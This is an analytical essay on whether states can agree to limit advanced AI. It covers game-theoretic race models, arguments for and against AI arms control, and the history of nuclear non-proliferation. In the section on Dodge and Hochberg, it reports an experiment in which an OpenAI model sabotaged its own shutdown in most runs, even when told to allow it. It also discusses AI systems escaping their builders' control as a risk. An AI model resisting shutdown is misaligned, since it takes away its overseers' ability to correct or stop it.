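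With these values, the game switches from one type to the other at a risk of 10 per cent. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same set-up and gives the general rule: if catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, the switch happens at a risk of 1/(k + 1). For a leader who thought catastrophe 99 times as bad, it would happen at 1 per cent. The switching point does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. By contrast, the post treats building nuclear weapons as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since the builder pays a modest cost and may gain a great deal if its opponent is unarmed.

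A game of Chicken arises when two projects are much more dangerous than one, perhaps because each developer skips tests to stay ahead of the other. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent if one state builds and 30 per cent if both do.

| Chicken (5% or 30% risk) | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −1.4 |
| Build | 0.5 | −2.7 |

In a game of chicken, each state wants to build, but only if the other does not. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves loses, and both die if neither does. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, considers the AI race closer to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. He borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. A holdout benefits from everyone else's caution, so a government has reason to look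 more reckless than it is.

Two governments can also disagree about the risk, and so about whether an agreement is worth keeping. If one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first will build whatever the second does. The second would have kept an agreement with a state that shared its fears, but it will build once it understands that the first is less worried.

### How much suspicion is enough

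In the assurance game, a state has to guess. Let q be the probability it gives to its rival's building. If it builds, it expects −1.0 × (1 − q) − 1.8 × q. If it refrains, it expects −2.6 × q. Building is the better choice when

q > 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56

A government will therefore keep the agreement if it thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to build, but break it if it thinks the likelihood is 60 per cent. A misread satellite photograph or a boastful speech could raise its estimate by that much, even if the rival has taken no step towards building.

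The tipping point depends on how dangerous the state thinks the technology is:

| Believed risk of catastrophe | Suspicion above which a state builds |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None needed |
| 15% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% |

The tipping point also depends on how much the state fears defeat. If being dominated is worth −3 instead of −1, the tipping point at a 20 per cent risk falls from 56 to 38 per cent. Hostility between states may therefore make an agreement much more fragile, even if it leaves the game unchanged.

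A state may also build because it suspects that a rival fears it. Suppose state A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B's leaders dismiss the danger and will build regardless. That alone is not enough to make A build. But A also has to consider the 60 per cent chance that B's leaders share its fears, because such leaders might build out of fear of A. If A puts the chance that they would at 30 per cent, its estimate of the chance that B will build rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58. A then builds, even though it wanted restraint and B may have wanted it too.

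More states make this worse. Suppose a state has five possible rivals, each equally likely to build and each deciding independently. If the risk stays at 20 per cent and all who build have an equal chance of dominating, the state will build once it thinks each rival is only about 16 per cent likely to do so. A coalition whose members all prefer restraint can therefore break because they merely suspect that a state capable of building the system is holding out.

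The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that has drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence, describes how fear of one outside state could spread. If members discover an outside project, they will probably try to sabotage it. If they have chips of their own and doubt that the sabotage will work, they may leave the agreement and join the race. Even a harmless outsider weakens the coalition, since members have to pay to monitor it and may suspect one another of moving forbidden research there. Companies in the outside state can sell AI services more cheaply because they bear no compliance costs, and their competitors elsewhere then lobby their own governments not to join. The team argues that suspicion need not break up a coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips, because few outsiders could build anything in time.

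A state that begins to race in self-defence adds to the fear it is responding to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this one of their main objections to the view that a great power should race because its rival will. That view treats the rival's decision as fixed, but a rival in an assurance game decides partly on the basis of what it sees the other side doing.

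### What models of the race add

The illustration leaves out that racing states also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity measures how bad it is for a team to see another succeed, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

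If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is enmity and μ is the range over which skill varies. The formula applies when μ is smaller than en; otherwise, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It rises to 80 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams at half the enmity. Nobody can measure μ for a real technology, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that relations between rivals can matter as much as the technology.

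More awkwardly for supporters of verification, knowledge makes this race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if they learn how skilled they are, because teams that find they are weak or closely matched cut corners. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information about a rival's capability can either raise or lower the danger. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot choose to stop. Their result concerns how far ahead a racing rival is, whereas a state in an assurance game most needs to know whether its rival is racing at all.

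In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what the safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing by both firms is no longer stable, but they can sustain pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At levels in between, they can sustain either pattern. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because one can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

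*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, shows that whether a race is most dangerous when the rivals are level depends on how hostile and how capable they are. States in its model learn about a technology over time and can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. If hostility is moderate, or the lagging state has little chance of winning, the lagging state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it does not yet understand. Catching up would then make it more careful, because it could compete with a safer version. Export controls that keep a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore produce a more reckless holdout than controls that leave it little chance of winning.

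The same paper finds that research to make a technology safer can backfire by encouraging states to deploy it. In the illustration, if safety work cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 8 per cent, building alone would be worth 0.2 instead of −1.0, and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had run no risk because they had refrained would then both build and run a risk of 8 per cent. A large enough improvement does reduce the danger, and so does almost any improvement if the states were going to build anyway.

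Recent models disagree about whether the fear of a shared disaster can stop a race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two states choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. First place is worth A and second place B, x is the chance that a state at normal speed beats one that accelerates, and c is a cost that both bear if either accelerates. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

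(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place 2, and x is 25 per cent. The left-hand side is then 2, so a shared cost above 2 makes restraint stable. When the states choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, restraint is easier to sustain if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. As AGI comes to seem imminent, the threat to punish a cheat in later rounds deters less. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

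*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that states race however large the catastrophe would be, because it falls on winner and loser alike. The illustration suggests why. If the rival is certain to build, a state faces a 20 per cent chance of −9 whether or not it builds too. Because that risk is the same either way, building is better by 0.8, and would be even if the loss were −9,000. But if the rival would refrain, the state can prevent the catastrophe by refraining too, so the size of the loss matters a great deal. Leaders who think the other side's project is inevitable will behave as the model predicts, even if they are wrong.

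In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad the loss of control would have to be before two states stopped racing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk, and compare the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence with the value of a safe win. Under their formulas, evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, racing and pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

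In their model, the leading state may also tolerate a holdout. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both race or both pause, it pauses once the cost passes about 1.4, even if its rival races. The rival goes on racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Some of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and their model favours a pause in assuming that it only delays the contest and that one of the two states still wins safely in the end. A state that expects to win would give up more under an indefinite ban.

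### If building is suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a state that correctly understood the danger would have no motive to defect. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, published online with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence serve its builders, so the first state to build one would die with everyone else. A government that understood this would want to join a ban and help enforce it. They think people who expect defection are imagining a different gamble, with perhaps a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. They concede that some state might take that gamble.

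The illustration supports both parts of the argument. At a 5 per cent risk, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 100 per cent, a state gets −9 whenever anybody builds, so it can gain nothing by building. Whether the conclusion applies to real governments depends on how many of them would come to believe that the risk is close to 100 per cent.

Average expert opinion is nowhere near that. Roussel and colleagues report that median estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI tend to be about 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. With the payoffs used here, well-informed people would therefore disagree about which game they were in. A government that wanted to build could find respectable scientists to tell it that the odds were good. Evidence may narrow the range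 of estimates, but only the catastrophe itself would be certain to settle the disagreement.

Leaders may also accept a risk they fully understand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. There are milder precedents. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe recount that President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that a subordinate's foolish act could start a nuclear war. A leader may also have private reasons to take the risk. One reader of the LessWrong post observed that a superintelligence built soon could let an ageing ruler live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

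Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Eisenhower accepted a small chance of disaster, which is very different from choosing certain death. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies. This is good evidence that rulers avoid what they recognise as suicide. It is weaker evidence that they would recognise a technology as suicidal if every new version had so far made its owners richer.

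Their other answer does not require every leader to agree that superintelligence is dangerous. If the great powers believed their survival was at stake and made clear they would act on that belief, a ruler who thought superintelligence harmless would still have to fear them. This reply is strong when the doubter is a small state, but it fails if the doubter is the United States or China, because the threat would then have to come from states that could not safely carry it out.

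A better understanding of the danger can help even if leaders are not certain of doom. In the table of tipping points, raising the perceived risk from 20 to 50 per cent raises the level of suspicion an agreement can survive from 56 to 89 per cent. But each government would also have to know that the others had changed their minds, and briefing one government privately does not reassure the rest.

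### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, argue that the United States should not seek an agreement. They believe that American and Chinese aims for the world order conflict, that AI is a means to those aims, and that China would enter an agreement only to gain an advantage. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that a slowdown would help China catch up, because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

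They add that arms control depends on counting things, and AI offers little to count. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They cite as precedent Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They want the United States to deny chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent to China and its allies, and to build AI as fast as it can.

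If they are right that China would certainly cheat, their conclusion follows even in the assurance game, where a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too (−1.8) than by holding back (−2.6). Their case is strongest against an agreement that rests on promises alone. Denial also has the practical advantage of not needing Beijing's consent.

The weakness in their argument is that the payoffs leave out the possibility that an American system might escape American control, which moving faster would make more likely. Yet they report an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, or 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They also accept that such behaviour makes it very important to control the spread of the most capable systems. If the risk of losing control is real, the United States can be worse off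 winning a race than under joint restraint.

Their remedy also depends on controlling inputs they doubt can be controlled. They write that computing time, model weights and talent do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings, but they want export controls on all three, and they describe how restricted chips already reach Chinese users through resellers and cloud services. They can reply that imperfect export controls still slow a rival, while a treaty the rival evades slows only the side that keeps it. That distinction is fair, but it holds only while the inputs remain scarce. The estimates they cite put the half-life of the American advantage at five to ten years. After that, the United States could face a capable rival with no agreement in place.

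Dodge and Hochberg are also selective in their historical cases, omitting the NPT, which most of its members have kept. But the NPT mostly binds states that could do without nuclear weapons, and they would say that no great power thinks it can do without AI.

An official in Beijing could make the same argument with the names reversed. He would see a rival that restricts China's access to chips, whose president has vowed to keep its lead, and whose strategists advise it to race regardless of what China does. He would have no more reason to trust American courts than Dodge and Hochberg have to trust the Communist Party. If he thought the United States was more than 56 per cent likely to build, on the illustration's figures he would advise his government to build too, even if it had been willing to stop.

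## What happened when states refused nuclear controls

American and Soviet officials had a similar argument about trust in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb and offered to give it up. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). By the end of the year the Soviet Union had refused his plan, and the plan had failed. Several states also refused the NPT when it came into force a generation later, but the treaty survived.

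### International ownership and the order of steps

Baruch took most of his plan from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other experts wrote for the State Department in March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that these experts did not believe inspection alone could work. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. States would keep peaceful reactors and laboratories, using fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless for weapons, which the experts wrongly believed was possible.

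The Authority would also spread its plants over several countries. If the scheme collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own territory, no state would have a decisive head start. The United States would hand over its bombs, material and factories in stages once the Authority existed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, enforcement would rely on openness and joint security measures, with no immediate punishment, so the scheme could work only if Washington and Moscow cooperated.

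Baruch, a financier, made the plan friendlier to business by leaving mining and refining to private companies. He also made it tougher, demanding "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly by atomic attack. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could shield itself from punishment, and he wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that put disarmament first.

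| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | International authority owns and runs them | Authority runs the dangerous plants; companies mine and refine | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Handed over late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Openness and joint security measures | Swift punishment without a veto | Penalties under national law; the veto stays |

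The order of steps determined what each side would have left if the deal collapsed halfway. After the uranium survey in Baruch's plan, the United States would have known how much uranium the Soviet Union had, and could have withdrawn with its own bombs and secrets intact. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared it to a card game in which Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and had to show both before Washington decided whether to play. Gromyko's plan put the United States at risk instead, because the Americans would have destroyed the only bombs in the world within three months, while Moscow could have vetoed any action against a country that cheated.

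Most of the public argument was about the veto, which mattered much less. Wallace and the commentator Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation in the UN would be over anyway. The other states could then do what they thought necessary, including going to war, without a vote in the Security Council. But Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in his speeches that it was hard for him to compromise.

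### Why Moscow refused

Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after Hiroshima. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil because they would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and the United States could have used that knowledge to bomb the plants. Moscow also distrusted the international authority proposed as their owner, because the United States and its friends dominated the UN of 1946. D. V. Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such authority to be American in practice. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition to international control.

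Washington's own commitment to international control was weak. Many officials thought the bomb made up for the army's demobilisation and gave American diplomats leverage. Few feared an arms race, because they expected to stay far ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon, and American military planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 Washington had given up hope of an agreement and both governments were negotiating for propaganda.

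In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The vote did not start this arms race, because the American and Soviet bomb programmes had continued throughout the negotiations. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress from the time of the first strategic arms talks, says that the attempt failed and the arms race followed, which is accurate only as chronology.

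### Stalin, the plan or the situation

Historians who blame Stalin think he would have refused any form of international control. Gromyko later wrote that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". If so, a fairer American plan would still have failed, though it would have changed who got the blame. But Gromyko was writing forty years afterwards, and he had delivered the refusal himself. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American side.

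Others blame the plan. Moscow rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to a RAND study, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux et al., 2025). That is how Hatz (2025) summarizes the study in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. The RAND study's lesson for AI is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

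A less flattering explanation is that American mismanagement led to the failure. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress liked him, gave him the power to make policy, and soon regretted it. Baruch brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy. The scientists who favoured international control spent much of 1946 on a separate fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. One historian suspects Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy.

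Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved it, because only one side had nuclear weapons and any sequence of steps would have left one side exposed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The events that might have changed the outcome were unlikely ones, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or a rough balance of nuclear and conventional forces. This is the most useful explanation for anyone designing an AI agreement, because more reasonable leaders would face the same difficulty. The United States would repeat Baruch's order of steps if it offered to share control of frontier AI after China had declared all its data centres, and China would repeat Gromyko's order if it demanded that American companies first delete their best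 models.

According to Hatz, the RAND study also holds that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from others. It argues that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. In some of the race models described earlier, however, closely matched rivals take the greatest risks. Parity may therefore make the period before a deal more dangerous, even if it makes the deal easier to reach.

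### Why the NPT could survive a refusal

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only if every other state capable of building one came under the same control. In 1946 that meant above all the Soviet Union. Without Soviet participation, the Authority could still have owned mines in Canada and the Belgian Congo, but the United States would have been disarming while its rival remained free to arm. A Soviet refusal was therefore enough to remove every other state's reason to go ahead.

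The NPT was meant to limit how many states had the bomb. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals, so none of them had to disarm in the hope that a state outside the treaty would do the same. Egypt's or Australia's promise not to build a bomb kept most of its value whatever India did.

Even France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join the treaty until 1992, and it worked without them for 22 years. American officials believed that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, which Article I would have forbidden if China had been a member. The United States and the Soviet Union never refused the treaty, which they had drafted together and which required little of either. Its survival shows that a limit on how many states have a weapon can withstand refusals by smaller states and by powers that already have the weapon, but not that it could survive opposition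 from one of its two main sponsors.

Proposals for AI divide in a similar way. A ban on superintelligence for every state, enforced by states that give up their own projects, has the same weakness as Baruch's plan. An agreement that let today's leaders keep frontier AI and tried to stop others from getting it could still be useful without the cooperation of a few states. But it would not prevent an accident at a laboratory that was allowed to continue, and the excluded states could make the same complaint that non-nuclear states have made since 1968.

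### The forecasts and the nine

American forecasters underestimated how quickly a determined rival could build a nuclear bomb. A 1949 intelligence report, which Asterisk cites, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Forecasters then overestimated how many other states would build their own.

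Kennedy based his warning of March 1963 on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might acquire the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four states already had it, so his list implied as many as twelve by 1973. Only China and Israel had joined them by then, bringing the total to six. India and South Africa built weapons later, and the other four never did. The list did not include Pakistan or North Korea, which were much poorer than most of the states on it.

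After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them, and South Africa later disarmed, so nine countries now have nuclear weapons. About two dozen others have kept some of the skills and facilities that would help them build a bomb faster.

The forecasters had mostly judged states by what they could build. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to build nuclear weapons had yet resisted the temptation. That was a fair reading of a very short record, but it soon became wrong. The forecasts may also have helped prevent what they predicted, because alarm about a world of twenty nuclear powers gave Washington and Moscow a reason to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A forecast that every state able to build superintelligence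 will do so could likewise fail, either because some states choose not to build it or because the forecast prompts governments to control it. But the present leaders in AI most resemble the first states to build nuclear weapons, which were great powers in a hurry.

### The states that built the bomb anyway

Holdouts and states that turned back had similar motives. Nearly all of them feared a particular enemy.

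| State | Position under the NPT | Main motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Hostile neighbours | Bomb by about 1967, never acknowledged |
| India | Never joined | China's bomb; status | Tests in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | India | Tests in 1998 |
| North Korea | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 | The United States; loss of Soviet support | Six tests, 2006 to 2017 |
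| South Africa | Joined 1991 | Isolation; war in Angola | Six bombs, dismantled from 1989 |
| Sweden | Signed 1968 | The Soviet Union | Dropped its plans in the 1960s |
| South Korea | Ratified 1975 | North Korea; American troop withdrawals | Stopped under American pressure |
| Taiwan | Ratified 1970 | China | Stopped under American pressure in the 1970s and in 1988 |

India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb in 1964. Its governments objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would let China keep its bomb while forbidding India from having one. India's 1974 explosion used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The sanctions that followed India's 1998 tests did not last. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule against nuclear trade with states that do not put all their facilities under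 safeguards. India had waited long enough, and was useful enough as a partner, to get much of what other states had joined the treaty for.

Pakistan's nuclear programme was a response to India's. Its leaders decided to build a bomb in 1972, weeks after a war in which India had helped split the country in two, and stepped up the effort after the Indian test. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who made the 1972 decision, had said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to pay for a bomb. Pakistan repeatedly said that it would join the NPT if India did. The bomb spread through fear from the United States to the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan, with each state responding to the one before. The assurance game predicts this spread of suspicion. Yet no state built a bomb in response to Pakistan's, and Japan did not build one even though it had China and later North Korea to fear.

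Israel built its bomb with a reactor and a plutonium plant from France, but it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Its silence has made it easier for neighbouring governments not to respond. Egypt joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 even though it was fairly sure Israel had the bomb. An open Israeli test might have made joining politically impossible.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 when inspectors pressed for more access, and suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it needed to give only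 the one remaining day of notice. The treaty's other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, North Korea is the only state that has left the treaty, and no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is impressive but narrow, because North Korea separated plutonium while it was a member and used it after leaving. A similar exit from an AI agreement could be quicker, since a state might prepare its chips and data under the agreement's protection and need only months to finish after leaving.

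### How one holdout supplied others

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that served the European enrichment firm Urenco. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers, and later ran the plant that produced the country's highly enriched uranium. From the late 1980s he used his contacts to sell centrifuge technology as well as buy it. Iran obtained designs and components, followed by North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a nearly complete enrichment plant and received drawings of a bomb. Middlemen in Dubai handled orders, and a factory in Malaysia made parts.

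Khan's business collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Musharraf pardoned him. Khan later withdrew the confession. How much Pakistan's army and government knew is still disputed.

Khan's sales did serious damage, though less than one might expect. Of the three customers, only North Korea built a bomb, and it had already made its own plutonium. Libya never got its plant working, and much of the equipment was still in crates when it gave up its weapons program. Iran gained the most in the long run, because it developed its enrichment industry from the Pakistani design. A state that buys centrifuge designs still has to make thousands of machines spin reliably for years before it can build a bomb, which gives other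 states time to notice.

Many of Khan's suppliers worked in countries that belonged to the NPT, among them Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and Malaysia. Pakistan's refusal gave the network a base, but the network relied on weak controls in member states to get its equipment. Stolen or purchased model weights would be worse than stolen centrifuge drawings, because the weights are the finished product.

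### States that turned back

Sweden began its nuclear weapons research in 1945 and could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s. Its military leaders wanted small nuclear weapons to use against a Soviet invasion fleet. The programme lost support because it would have taken money from the ordinary forces, because many in the governing Social Democratic party opposed it, and because officials came to expect American help in a war despite Sweden's neutrality. The government had already decided against building a bomb by the time it signed the NPT.

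The United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on its protection to press them to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret programme after Washington withdrew a division of troops in 1971, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials told him that he was putting the alliance and the finance for his power reactors at risk, and he cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan, which had begun its work after China's first test, gave way to similar pressure in the 1970s. It then resumed the work in secret and continued until 1988, when a senior scientist who worked for the CIA left for the United States with proof.

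South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It enriched its own uranium while Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in Angola and most of the world was shunning the apartheid government. By 1989 the Cubans were leaving, the Cold War was ending and President de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. He may also not have wanted to leave six bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 but did not disclose the bombs until 1993. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic aid and security assurances.

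None of these states was a great power. Each gave up a weapon or a programme when it feared its enemy less, or when it risked losing a protector that it needed more than the bomb. The United States and China have no such protector, so if either refused a limit on AI, the pressure that worked on Seoul and Taipei would not be available.

### How much the treaty itself achieved

The small number of nuclear states does not prove that the NPT worked, because the states that joined may not have wanted the bomb. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate statistically. One government gladly signs because it never wanted a bomb. Another wants one but signs under pressure, and safeguards and the threat of sanctions then hold it back. A third signs but regrets it after a change of leaders. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that all three look the same in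 the data, and that governments with nuclear ambitions have every reason to hide them.

Simply comparing states inside the treaty with those outside it can mislead. Suppose that 100 states have little interest in the bomb and a 1 per cent chance of pursuing it in any year, that 20 keen states have a 10 per cent chance, and that the treaty changes nobody's behaviour. If 95 of the uninterested states and 5 of the keen ones join, the average chance is 1.45 per cent among members and 7.75 per cent among the rest. The members' average is about a fifth of the others', even though the treaty had no effect.

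The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated from the country's circumstances how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. In the matched sample, the estimated yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If these are chances of starting a programme, and each year is independent, the chance of starting one within ten years is about 50 per cent for a non-member and 11 per cent for a member.

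CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, though not proof. Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. Their finding is also clearer than those of 13 earlier studies, of which six found that membership went with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Nuclear programmes are few and their starting dates are often secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the answer.

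Another statistical study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, followed states as they pursued, acquired and gave up nuclear weapons. It found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states without a weapons programme from starting one, but makes states that already have one less likely to abandon it. It also found that states with the latent ability to build a bomb are more likely to pursue one, but also more likely to turn back, since a state that can restart easily gives up less by stopping. If AI is similar, an agreement would do most good before governments have set up their own projects, and a state might accept a pause more readily if it could keep its engineers and chips.

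The individual histories suggest that the treaty had a modest effect. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had weapons programmes or ambitions when it opened for signature, and they declined to join. Sweden had already decided against nuclear weapons by then, and South Africa disarmed before it joined. Both made these decisions for reasons other than the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence of an effect, because the treaty gave Washington a standard to hold them to, although Washington had to apply the pressure itself. Membership probably mattered most to undecided states that wanted to know that their neighbours were not arming.

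### Protection and luck

For some states, American protection explains the decision not to build a bomb at least as well as the treaty does. From the 1970s the United States renewed its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that did without the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. West Germany and Japan, both on McNamara's list, were under American protection. South Korea tried to develop a bomb when that protection seemed to be weakening, and in recent polls a majority of South Koreans have favoured a national bomb.

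An ally's protection was not enough to stop some states from building nuclear weapons, and it was not always needed. France built its bomb while a member of NATO because President de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. North Korea built one despite its alliance treaty with China. Sweden and South Africa gave up their nuclear weapons programs without any formal guarantee. As with the treaty, the effect of guarantees would be hard to isolate statistically, because a state that protects an ally also monitors it and threatens to withdraw its protection.

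A nuclear umbrella also requires somebody to keep nuclear weapons, so limiting the number of nuclear states depended partly on the arsenals that Article VI was supposed to reduce. Promises without an umbrella have proved unreliable. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine had never controlled the launch of the weapons on its soil, so keeping them would have been difficult and perhaps dangerous. Even so, other governments will have noticed that the assurance did not prevent the invasions.

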